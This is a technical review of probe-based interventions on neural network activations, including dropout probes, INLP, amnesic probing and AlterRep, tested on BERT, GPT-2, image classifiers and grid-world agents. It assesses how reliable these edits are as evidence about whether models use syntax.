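| made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| a complete branch of the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

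For each shortcut, HANS has five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcuts, since 2,158 of its pairs support the first one and only 261 contradict it.

A BERT trained on MNLI scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test set. It scored 16, 4 and 16 percent on the HANS pairs that contradict the three shortcuts, and 6 percent on pairs built from the same template as "The doctor near the actor danced". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from HANS's 30 templates to the training data, BERT scored 100 percent in every group.

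### Two models that did not respond

Tucker and colleagues trained one model on MNLI alone (NLI) and another on MNLI and HANS (NLI-HANS). They gave both models ambiguous prompts. In one, the premise is "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and the hypothesis is "The keys are green". The answer is "entailment" if "which are green" describes the keys, and "neutral" if it describes the cabinets, because the keys could then be any color.

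Both models answered "entailment" to every prompt, with or without edits. Tucker and colleagues tried distance probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and losses from 0.05 to 0.3. No edit changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1 percent.

Tucker and colleagues then took 486 prompts from HANS and edited the first sentence toward its correct parse. Before the edits, the NLI model scored 50 percent by always answering "entailment", and NLI-HANS scored 99 percent. The edits changed neither score significantly. They concluded that the models may not use syntax, and that adding HANS to the training data may not be enough to make a model use it.

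### Floor and ceiling effects

A model that always gives the same answer may be so confident in it that even a substantial internal change barely affects the probabilities. Models compute a raw score, or logit, for each label and then convert the logits to probabilities. With only two labels, the probability of the first depends on the difference d between their logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. An edit must reduce d by 2.4 to lower p from 0.999 to 0.989, but by only 0.06 to lower p from 0.80 to 0.79. Near the middle, a reduction of 2.4 could take p from 0.77 to 0.23 and reverse the answer.

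A limit of 1 percent is therefore strong evidence against an effect if the models gave "entailment" a probability of 80 percent, but weak evidence if they gave it 99.9 percent. Tucker and colleagues do not report this probability. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring the logit difference when using a related method that replaces a model's activations with those from another input. The choice of measure can also change which parts of a prompt seem important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), when GPT-2 XL recalled a fact, the last token of the subject appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

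The HANS scores have similar limits. NLI-HANS scored 99 percent, with only about five of the 486 prompts wrong, so a perfect intervention could have raised its score by just one point. The NLI model got about 243 wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve. But accuracy changes only when the model switches labels, so an edit that only made the model less sure of a wrong answer would not affect the score.

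A correct parse might also have no effect simply because the model's embeddings already contain it, so the edit has almost nothing to change. In that case, the null result is weak evidence that NLI-HANS ignores the parse, since the model could already be using it. The NLI model's wrong answers, however, would themselves suggest that it ignores a parse it has available.

### Whether the two models use syntax

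The conclusion that the NLI model ignores syntax on these prompts is plausible, because every word of "The keys are green" appears in the sentence before it, and a model that relies on word overlap would answer "entailment" whatever the parse. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) provide evidence in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that such models have syntactic information but fail to use it. They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and added up to 1,215 of the resulting pairs to BERT's training data. Accuracy on the pairs where word overlap is misleading rose from 28 to 73 percent. It also rose for constructions absent from the added pairs, such as relative clauses (from 33 to 83 percent). So few examples could hardly have taught BERT those constructions from scratch. Passive sentences remained difficult, though, so BERT may lack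 some of the syntactic information it needs for them.

Tucker and colleagues tested only one model trained on MNLI alone. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 such BERTs, whose accuracy on the template with "near the actor" ranged from 0 to 35 percent, with a mean of 12. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did relatively well on examples with misleading word overlap used syntactic features, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. The weights of all 100 are public, so researchers could apply the same edits to models from both groups. A reliable method should find larger effects in the models that used syntactic features.

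NLI-HANS is harder to judge, because a model can score well on HANS without a full parse. Compare two of the templates:

- "The actor and the professor shouted" implies "The professor shouted".
- "The managers near the scientist shouted" does not imply "The scientist shouted".

A model can distinguish these by a single word, "and" or "near". Even a model that uses syntax here might depend on the type of link between the nouns, which distance probes do not predict. In the kind of parse used in these experiments, the two trees differ only slightly. "Professor" is two links from the verb and "scientist" is three.

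To see whether BERT had just memorized the templates, McCoy and colleagues tested it on some that they had left out of training. It scored 39 percent on the "near the scientist" template, up from 6 percent with MNLI alone. For sentences such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", which does not imply "The senator saw the actor", the score rose from 1 to 93 percent. BERT had therefore learned something more general than the individual templates, but didn't apply it everywhere.

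This also limits what the ambiguous prompts can show about NLI-HANS. No HANS template resembles "the keys in the cabinets which are green", so the model may have relied on word overlap for such prompts while using syntax on sentences closer to its training data.

### Inserting the wrong parse

A more informative test would be to edit NLI-HANS toward the wrong parse. In "The doctor near the actor danced", the edit would make "actor" the subject of "danced". If the model uses the parse, its answer to "The actor danced" should move toward "entailment". The model was already 99 percent accurate, so a correct parse could barely improve its accuracy, but a wrong one could lower it substantially. The experimenter should still record the logit difference, because a moderate edit might shift a very confident model's output without changing its answer.

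Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish restoring correct activations, which tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behavior, from inserting incorrect ones, which tests whether the originals are necessary. The two tests can give different results when information is redundant. If either of two components is enough for the right answer, corrupting one has no effect, but repairing one when both are corrupted restores the answer. A wrong parse might therefore have to replace every copy of the correct parse that the model can use, so dropout probes are a natural choice for the second test.

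Similar interventions have worked before. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, changed BERT's information about where relative clauses begin and end, and its word predictions changed in line with English grammar. Interventions can also change the outputs of a BERT trained on NLI. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tested whether such a model uses stored information about word relations, such as that pugs are dogs, by swapping vectors between pairs of examples about 7 million times. For several large groups of examples, the outputs changed as they would if the model used that information.

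The wrong-parse test would need a control for edits that merely scramble the embedding. NLI-HANS answered "entailment" to every ambiguous prompt, so "entailment" may be its default answer to unfamiliar sentences. A scrambled embedding could then produce the predicted switch to "entailment". Sentences for which the wrong parse predicts the opposite switch would help rule this out. For example, "The authors called the judges near the doctor" implies "The authors called the judges", but it would not if "doctor" were the object of "called". If the edit moved the model away from "entailment" on this sentence and toward it on the sentence about the actor, a default answer could not explain both changes.

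## Dropout probes in image classifiers, driving agents and GPT-2

In January 2022, three months before the BERT study, Tucker and colleagues used dropout probes to make edits in an image classifier, in simulated cars, and in two agents that have to find each other on a grid. Later that year, Eisape and colleagues used them to edit partial parses in GPT-2.

The January study had a practical aim. If a person knows something that a network has missed, such as that another car is nearby, an edit could write it into the network's activations without any retraining. Each task also has a clear measure of success, so a better edit should lead to better performance. The percentages below are the share of images classified correctly in the first row, and the share of successful episodes in the others:

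| Task | Information inserted | No edit | With edits | Role of dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Animal or vehicle | 51% | 53% with a standard one-layer probe | 54% at high rates |
| Traffic junction | Whether another car is at the intersection | 86% | Above 99% | No difference from 0 to 0.8; 94% at 0.9 |
| Lost child | The child's true location | 0% | Up to nearly 80% | Helped above 0.5, sometimes hurt at low rates |
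| Blindfolded parent | Nearby obstacles | About 50% | Higher | Rates of 0.5 to 0.8 often beat 0 |
| Both problems at once | Location and obstacles | 0% | Up to 72% | Best result at 0.7 |

### Animals and vehicles

The image classifier, a six-layer network from an online tutorial, sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Tucker and colleagues trained probes on its third layer to tell animals from vehicles, then edited the activations for 1,000 test images toward the correct category.

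Dropout raised the share of correct images from 53 to 54 percent, or about ten more per 1,000. The gain was clearest with 600 gradient steps, the most the researchers tried. They repeated the experiment with five classifiers and describe the benefit as consistent, but they report no significance test. Making the probe nonlinear seems to have mattered more. They write that a two-layer probe "dramatically outperformed" the one-layer probe, while a three-layer probe helped less.

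A simple baseline would have shown how much of the inserted information the classifier used. For a picture of an animal, one could ignore the four vehicle classes and take the highest-scoring animal class. If this also gave 54 percent, the dropout edit would have captured nearly all the benefit, but if it gave 60 percent, most of the information would have gone unused.

The stopping rule may also have favored dropout. Edits ran for a fixed number of steps or until the probe's loss fell below 0.001. With the usual classification loss, that means the probe is 99.9 percent confident, and dropout tends to make a probe less confident. If both limits applied here, edits using standard probes could have stopped early while edits using dropout probes continued. That would fit the finding that dropout helped most when the step limit was high.

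### Cars at an intersection

In the traffic task, each car's network received the car's position and the contents of the eight neighboring cells of a grid, and output either "go" or "stop". After training, the cars collided in fewer than 1 percent of episodes. Tucker and colleagues then ran episodes with two cars and hid nearby cars from one of them. At every time step, they used 50 gradient steps to edit that car's activations to match the true state of the intersection.

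The standard probe already restored the success rate to more than 99 percent, so dropout could add less than one point. With 100 episodes per evaluation, a single collision changes the rate by a full point. The experiment therefore cannot show whether dropout improved the edits themselves. The same ceiling effect limits the HANS scores of the NLI-HANS model. Reducing the number of gradient steps until the standard probe sometimes failed would have left room for dropout to do better.

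The success rate also depends only on collisions, so an edit that made the car wait longer than necessary would score as well as one that gave it accurate information. To tell these edits apart, the experimenter would also need to measure how long the cars took to cross.

### A parent looking for a child

The third task left more room for improvement. On a five-by-five grid, a "parent" has 20 time steps to reach a "child" that cannot move. Each cell has a 10 percent chance of containing an obstacle, and a parent that hits one is stuck for the rest of the episode. The parent can detect obstacles next to it but not the child, so the child has to send its location. Tucker and colleagues trained five such teams, and all of them reached a 100 percent success rate.

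They then gave the child, which was in the upper right corner, false input from the upper left, and the parent never found it. Editing the child's activations toward the true location raised the success rate to nearly 80 percent. This is strong evidence that the edit inserted the intended information, because a general disturbance might have kept the parent from going to the wrong corner but would rarely have sent it to the one correct cell out of 25. The edit also had to affect the parent through the messages between the agents, which the probes had not been trained to decode.

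The researchers removed the blindfolded parent's data about obstacles and restored the information by editing. When they corrupted both agents, the best success rate was 72 percent. Without a working edit to the parent, about half of the trips would still have ended at an obstacle and the success rate would have been closer to 40 percent, so both edits must have contributed.

These agents were LSTMs, which carry their activations from one time step to the next. Editing the child at more time steps always helped, which suggests that a single edit left some of the false location in place. The network may then have copied it back into the parts the edit changed. With a dropout rate of 0.9, edits at the first two steps were enough to reach nearly 80 percent. This fits the idea that dropout spreads an edit over more of the copies, so less of the old information is left to return.

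When Tucker and colleagues edited only the first one or two steps, small positive dropout rates seemed to do worse than no dropout, which they call surprising. This doesn't match the linear example with a noisy and a clean copy, where even a small dropout rate moves the neglected copy closer to its correct value. Either these probes behave differently from the linear one, or the loss of accuracy at low rates outweighed the gain in coverage.

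### Whether measured redundancy predicts the benefit

Tucker and colleagues also measured redundancy in these agents, using the method they later applied to BERT. They split the parent's 128 hidden activations into two halves and estimated how much information each half carried about the eight neighboring cells. The estimate was 0.7 nats for each half and 0.8 nats for all 128 activations, so the two halves shared 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 nats. They write that this proves redundant encoding.

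The evidence is weaker than it was for BERT, where the estimates for the two halves added up to more than the total uncertainty about a word's depth. Here, the uncertainty about one cell with a 10 percent chance of an obstacle is

−(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) ≈ 0.33 nats

A parent equally likely to be anywhere on the grid has 5.76 neighboring cells on average, because cells at the edge have fewer neighbors. The total uncertainty is therefore at least 1.9 nats. The estimates for the two halves add up to only 1.4 nats, so the halves could in principle hold entirely different information. The conclusion that they overlap depends on the estimate of 0.8 nats for the whole state, which may be too low because of MINE.

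Even if we accept the redundancy estimates, they do not predict where dropout helps. Tucker and colleagues found positive redundancy in the traffic agents, where dropout made no difference, and in the parent and child, where it often helped. They reported no measurement for the image classifier. But the traffic result does not count against the redundancy explanation, because the standard probe had already solved the task.

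Dropout can improve performance only if the standard probe misses something that the network uses and the task leaves room for improvement. Overlap between two halves of the activations does not show that either condition holds. A fair test would compare several networks that differ in redundancy but have similar room for improvement, to see whether dropout helps more in the more redundant ones.

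### Partial parses in GPT-2

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its parse of an unfinished sentence must leave some links undecided. Eisape and colleagues described such a partial parse with a stack, a list of the pieces of the tree built so far. At each step, a parser either links the top two pieces, in either direction, or moves on to the next word.

"Even though the band left the party" has the NP/Z ambiguity from the tests on BERT. If the parser links "party" to "left", the party is what the band left. If it moves on without linking them, "the party" can become the subject of a new clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on."

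They trained three kinds of probe to predict the parser's next action from GPT-2's embeddings:

- The geometric probe calculates the action from distances and depths, as in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe.
- The MLP action probe passes the embeddings of the main words of the top two pieces through a small nonlinear network.
- The no-stack probe has no explicit stack and draws on the embeddings of all the earlier words.

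For each ambiguous sentence, Eisape and colleagues edited the embeddings toward one parse or the other and measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to various continuations. As predicted, edits through the MLP action probe made continuations that fit the chosen parse more likely, at several layers in both the smallest and the largest version of GPT-2. Edits through the other two probes did not have this effect, even though one of them, the no-stack probe, was the best of the three at predicting the parser's actions.

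Dropout alone did not make every probe suitable for editing. The form of the probe also mattered, as it had in the image classifier and in the 2021 experiments on BERT.

Two control continuations complicate the positive result. One, "that was raging", fits both parses, and the other, a period right after "party", fits neither. The researchers expected the first to become more likely after either edit and the second to stay the same, but the results did not follow this pattern. The edits probably changed something besides the choice between the two parses.

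The size of the largest effect is also uncertain. At layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, the paper gives the average increase in the likelihood of continuations such as "went on" as about eightfold, or 3 nats. But an eightfold increase is 3 bits (2³ = 8), or about 2.1 nats, and an increase of 3 nats is about twentyfold (e³ ≈ 20). The most likely explanation is that "nats" is a mistake for "bits".

Eisape and colleagues nevertheless call their effects small in absolute terms. Most continuations of several words are very unlikely to begin with, so even a large relative increase adds little probability. For example, an eightfold increase raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only 8 in 10,000.

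### Separate probes for reading and editing

Dropout makes a probe less accurate at parsing, so Eisape and colleagues trained two sets of probes. They read parses using probes with no dropout on the embeddings and edited them using probes with a dropout rate of 0.4. They write that a high dropout rate improved the edits, but give no figures. Two of them had also worked on the BERT study, so this is not an independent replication.

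Using separate probes for reading and editing makes sense. A probe for reading only has to predict the parse accurately, and it can use any copy to do so. For editing, a probe that covers more of the copies may be better even if it is somewhat less accurate.

The reading probe can also be used to check the edit. If it still detects the old parse after an edit through the other probe, the edit missed at least one copy. If it detects the new parse, the edit reached the copy that the reading probe uses, but the model might still use another. Eisape and colleagues do not report this check.

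### Later uses

No later study appears to have independently replicated the dropout results or edited a model through dropout probes. Researchers have used dropout in probes that only read from a model. *Refit the Probe* used a two-layer probe with a dropout rate of 0.1 to check whether its linear probes had missed nonlinear information, and found a gain of at most 0.75 percentage points.

Others have continued to edit through probes without adopting dropout. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, edited image classifiers by minimizing

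λ · (probe's error on the chosen property) + (distance between the edited and original activations)

The second term discourages long edits, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The 2021 method has no such term. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) describes that method as equivalent to an adversarial attack with no limit on the size of the change. A distance penalty would make it easier to tell whether dropout improves the direction of an edit or only its length.

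In one test, Laguna and colleagues got a null result much like the one from 2021. Their networks judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, and the edits inserted specific findings from radiologists' reports. A finding such as a fracture should be enough to classify an X-ray as abnormal, but the edits did not improve the networks' predictions until the researchers retrained the layers after the edited one to respond to them. The researchers suggest that the original networks may not have relied strongly on these findings. But the networks could also have used copies of the findings that the probes did not cover, which dropout probes could have tested.

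An edit can also change the output without producing the expected answer. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) applied the 2021 method with nonlinear probes that predicted intermediate values in a model's computation. The edits changed the probes' predictions and the model's answers, but the new answers were not the ones the edited values implied. An experimenter who only checked whether the output changed would have counted these edits as successful.

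The closest later work on language is by Hanna and Mueller, who retrained the MLP action probe on Pythia-70m, a small model that reads from left to right. They criticize the original study for using a probe that assumes a mechanism the model is unlikely to contain. They used their own probe only to read parses, and edited the model through sparse autoencoder features. Turning subject features up, turning object features down and changing features that mark the end of a clause reversed the model's preference in NP/Z sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

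They also measured how much the probe and the model relied on the same features. For each layer, they took the features that most influenced the model's choice of continuation and the same number that most influenced the probe. In layers 3 and 4, which contain features for grammatical roles, about 35 to 45 percent of the model's features were also in the probe's set, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. This suggests a partial mismatch between probe and model, which could weaken an edit without making it fail completely. If dropout works as Tucker and colleagues propose, by making a probe rely on more of what the model uses, the overlap should grow with the dropout rate. Repeating the measurement at several dropout rates would test this explanation more directly than measuring redundancy.

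## How far probe-based edits can be trusted

Dropout trains one probe to use many copies of a property. The other way to handle redundancy is to train linear probes one after another, each time removing from the embeddings whatever the last probe used. One kind of edit based on this method deletes a property, and another replaces it with its opposite. A later study compared these edits with gradient edits, using separate probes to check the results. No method fully changed its target property without disturbing a second one, and the study did not test dropout probes.

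### Training probes one after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove information such as gender from vectors that represent words or texts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. For a property with two values, the probe amounts to a single direction w, and its prediction depends only on how far an embedding extends along w.
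2. Set that component to zero in every embedding. If w has length 1, this replaces h with h − (w·h)w, and the probe can now only guess.
3. Train a new probe on the altered embeddings. It has to find another direction, at right angles to the first.
4. Remove that direction too, and continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

In the earlier example with a clean and a noisy copy of one signal, the first probe relies almost entirely on the clean copy. After that probe's direction is removed, a second probe can still explain about half of the signal's variance from the noisy copy. Two rounds of removal therefore eliminate both copies, including the one a standard probe neglects, but they also remove anything else stored in the embedding's two dimensions.

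Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from a set of word vectors, and 300 to remove it from BERT's vectors for short biographies. In the word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. A small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent, so the vectors still contained gender information that linear probes could not detect.

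The number of INLP rounds needed to hide a signal does not measure how many copies of it there are. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one well-chosen direction hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less. One of its methods removes the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. In the two-copy example, this direction is the diagonal, along which both copies vary with the signal. Removing it leaves only the difference between the copies, which is noise.

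### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test what BERT uses. They removed a property from the final layer's embeddings and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The words were visible to BERT in this test, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94 percent:

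| Property removed | Rounds | Directions removed | Accuracy afterward | Accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 18 | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 13 | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 22 | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 7 | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 18 | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 11 | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

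Each round removes one direction per value of the property, so erasing a property with many values removes many directions. Dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, are the closest of these properties to a parse. Erasing them removed 738 of the embedding's 768 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this information to predict words, but removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. When they repeated the test with masked words, 20 rounds removed all 768 dimensions, and word-prediction accuracy was 4.67 percent for both the targeted and the random removal.

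A second control supports the same conclusion. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also destroyed other information.

A null result can depend on the layer tested. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer did no harm, but removing it from some of the middle layers reduced accuracy when words were masked. BERT may therefore finish using this information before the last layer.

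### Whether later layers restore the property

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. When the words were visible, the new probes could recover broad parts of speech quite well after a removal in any of the first seven layers, scoring only 6 to 13 points below normal. After removals in the later layers, they scored 17 to 46 points below normal.

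With masked words, the pattern reversed. After a removal at layer 2, later probes reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common part of speech. Visible words probably differ because their identity survives the removal, so later layers can work out their part of speech again.

This is direct evidence that later layers can undo an edit, one of the four explanations for an unchanged answer. But it only covers deletion, and a network that fills in a missing property won't necessarily overwrite one that was changed to a new value. Also, if a new probe succeeds, that shows only that the property is present again, not that the model uses it.

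In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) treat the recovery as evidence that BERT does not store such properties only in linear form, because INLP removes everything a linear probe can find. That inference is reasonable, but the recovery does not require a second stored copy of the part of speech, since the word's identity would be enough to infer it.

### AlterRep

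AlterRep, the method from Ravfogel and colleagues' 2021 study of relative clauses, reverses a property where INLP deletes it. Eight rounds of INLP supply eight directions wᵢ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. AlterRep splits an embedding h into its components along these directions and a remainder r, which it leaves alone. It then gives every component the sign that makes its probe predict the chosen value:

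h⁺ = r + α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = r − α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

Setting α = 1 reflects any component on the wrong side of its probe's boundary across that boundary and leaves the others unchanged. In the two-copy example, this turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which is where a signal of 1 would put both copies. The dropout edit moved the noisy copy about half as far as it should have and the clean copy much too far.

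Ravfogel and colleagues tested sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". Editing the blank's embedding to place it inside the clause should therefore make the wrong verb, "are", more likely. In BERT-base, the edit had the expected effect at layers 5 to 8, raising the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it averaged only 8 percent before editing. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points.

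Their controls make this stronger evidence than a change in output alone. Edits along ten random sets of directions did not produce the pattern. The real edit also had no significant effect on sentences where the clause boundary should make no difference, such as those in which both nouns are plural. To limit side effects, they trained the probes only on sentences with past-tense verbs. Most English verbs have the same singular and plural form in the past tense, so the probes were unlikely to learn verb number by mistake.

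The main results used α = 4, which in the two-copy example would give (4, 4) instead of the correct (1, 1). The pattern was similar at other values, but errors also rose in the control sentences at α = 8 and, to a lesser degree, at α = 6. With as many as 32 or 64 directions, edits to the input layer also affected the control sentences.

AlterRep works only on two-valued properties, so it cannot insert a whole table of tree distances. But in many of Tucker and colleagues' test sentences, a single link determines the reading, such as whether "with" depends on "saw" or on "boy". An experimenter could treat that choice as a two-valued property and compare AlterRep with a dropout probe on the same sentences.

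### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies, Rastogi and Hockenmaier compared these methods with gradient edits in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They took two goals from Elazar and colleagues: an edit should be complete, fully changing the target property, and selective, leaving other properties alone.

The comparison used BERT and sentences from Wikipedia. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Canby and colleagues trained the editing probes on 40 percent of the sentences, trained separate validation probes on another 40 percent, and tested the edits on the rest. They therefore evaluated the edits with different probes from the ones used to make them, unlike in the 2021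 check on the QA model.

The validation probe gives each value of a property a probability. Canby and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance δ, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap:

completeness = 1 − δ(target property after the edit, goal)

selectivity = 1 − δ(other property before the edit, other property after it) / m

Here m is the largest possible shift. When an edit inserts a new value, the goal is a probability of 1 for that value, so completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives it. When an edit removes a property, the goal is equal probabilities for all values, and the distance is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

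Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S). Unlike an ordinary average, it is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing has a reliability close to zero even though it is perfectly selective.

These are the final-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
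|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, inserts the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | One gradient step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Combination of several attacks | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 40 gradient steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM's selectivity of 0.40 means that, on average, the prediction for "keys" moved 60 percent as far as it could have, although the edit was meant to change only "boy". For AlterRep the figure was 28 percent.

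INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that after removal, the validation probe still gave one of the two values an average probability of about 83 percent. AlterRep used the same probes and scored 1.00, so the probes' directions don't explain INLP's low score. Canby and colleagues suggest that a noun with no number corresponds to no English sentence, so a validation probe trained on real embeddings would not handle one well.

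AlterRep got its perfect score at α = 0.1, its best setting, whereas the original study used α = 4. The two studies probably scaled the directions differently. Otherwise, this edit would leave each component at a tenth of its original size, and it would be surprising for a separate probe to predict the new value with such high confidence.

### The pattern across layers

The final layer is the worst place to judge gradient edits. All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM at layer 4 gave the best result. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may store the subject's number in a more linear form near the output, where a powerful nonlinear edit causes unnecessary damage.

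This is moderately good news for the dropout experiments, whose edits usually had the largest effects in early layers. But Canby and colleagues capped the change to any activation at a fixed amount ε, whereas Tucker and colleagues ran their edits until the loss reached a chosen value or stopped improving. The edits by Tucker and colleagues may therefore have been less selective.

More reliable edits usually had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. At most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6 percent to almost zero. Gradient edits could reduce it as much, but only when ε was larger than the value at which they were most reliable. At those larger values, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. So the edit with the largest effect on the output is not always the most reliable, which matters for dropout probes because the main evidence for them is that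 their edits had larger effects.

### What a validation probe can miss

For their edits, Canby and colleagues tried probes with one to three hidden layers, four layer sizes and three learning rates, but they list no dropout. Their results therefore do not show how reliable dropout edits are.

Edits may work better when they change more of the redundant copies of syntactic information. FGSM takes a single step that moves every activation up or down by ε, however small its gradient. PGD takes 40 steps within the same limit and can adapt more closely to the editing probe. At the same ε, FGSM scored higher on completeness (0.89 against 0.73). FGSM may have changed more of the copies while PGD exploited details of one probe, but Canby and colleagues did not test this explanation.

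If dropout also makes an edit reach more copies, completeness should rise. But the usual validation probe might not detect the improvement, because it can miss the same copies as the editing probe. In the two-copy example, two standard probes trained on different data would both rely on the clean copy. The standard edit moves the noisy copy from 0 to 0.01 and the clean copy from 0 to 1.02. The second probe would measure a signal of 1, so the edit would seem complete even though the noisy copy had hardly changed.

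A standard validation probe would also give a misleading result for the dropout edit, which ends at (0.53, 1.82). It would predict 1.79, so the edit would appear to overshoot even though it is the only one that moved both copies. A better test would use several validation probes, each trained on a different part of the embedding, and report the worst result as well as the average. Because tree distances are numbers rather than categories, the test should also count overshooting as an error.

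### Correlated features

An edit with wider coverage is also more likely to change features that are only correlated with the parse. Suppose the first activation in the two-copy example instead encodes a different property, whose correlation with the signal is 0.71. The numbers are the same as before, so the dropout edit still moves this activation from 0 to 0.53, but that movement is now a side effect rather than a benefit. If the model's answer depends on this other property, the experimenter gets a false positive.

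Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can use features correlated with a property even when the property's own features are enough for 100 percent accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the probe's decision boundary and the nearest training examples.

For example, suppose the first number in each pair is the property's own feature and the second is a correlated one. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number separates them perfectly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both numbers equally raises the margin to 1.41, because the correlated feature agrees with the property in the examples nearest the boundary. So the probe will use the second number as well.

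Kumar and colleagues then tested removal on a model they had trained to detect contradictions between two sentences without relying on negation words like "never". Removing information about negation should not have affected this model. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, INLP eventually reduced the model to random guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the model relied on negation.

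Canby and colleagues first reply that critics had studied whether a model can be retrained to use a removed property, while causal probing is meant to find what an existing model already uses. This does not apply to the negation experiment, in which Kumar and colleagues kept the model's classifier frozen. The second, stronger reply is that the evidence concerns linear removal, not edits that insert a new value.

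An edit toward a new value leaves most of the embedding in place, whereas INLP removes one direction after another and may leave little. The experimenter can also predict which way such an edit should move the output, and random damage is unlikely to move it that way. But the proof is about the probe, so it applies however the experimenter then uses the probe. The scores of Canby and colleagues also show that inserting a value can have serious side effects. In the final layer, all three gradient methods had a selectivity of 0.40 or less, about half that of the removal methods.

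An edit that changes the output in the expected direction may still have acted on a correlated feature. In the test data, plural nouns before the verb were about twice as common after plural subjects as after singular ones. Editing with a probe trained on such data may therefore make both the subject and the later noun plural. The model would then switch to a plural verb whether it matched the verb to the subject or, wrongly, to the nearest noun.

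The Coordination sentences for the Mask model have a similar weakness. An edit toward the plural parse might also change a separate record of whether the subject is plural, and the model could choose "were" from that record alone. The NP/Z sentences are a useful second case because the model chooses between an adverb and a new subject, and a record of number would not explain that choice.

Davies and Khakzar cite the 2021 method of Tucker and colleagues as an example of a general tradeoff. A more powerful edit can change the intended property more completely, but it may also damage other properties, which would make it hard to attribute a changed output to the intended one.

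### Embeddings outside the normal range

An edit can also combine values that never occur together in a real embedding. Grant, Han and colleagues show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. They prove that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem.

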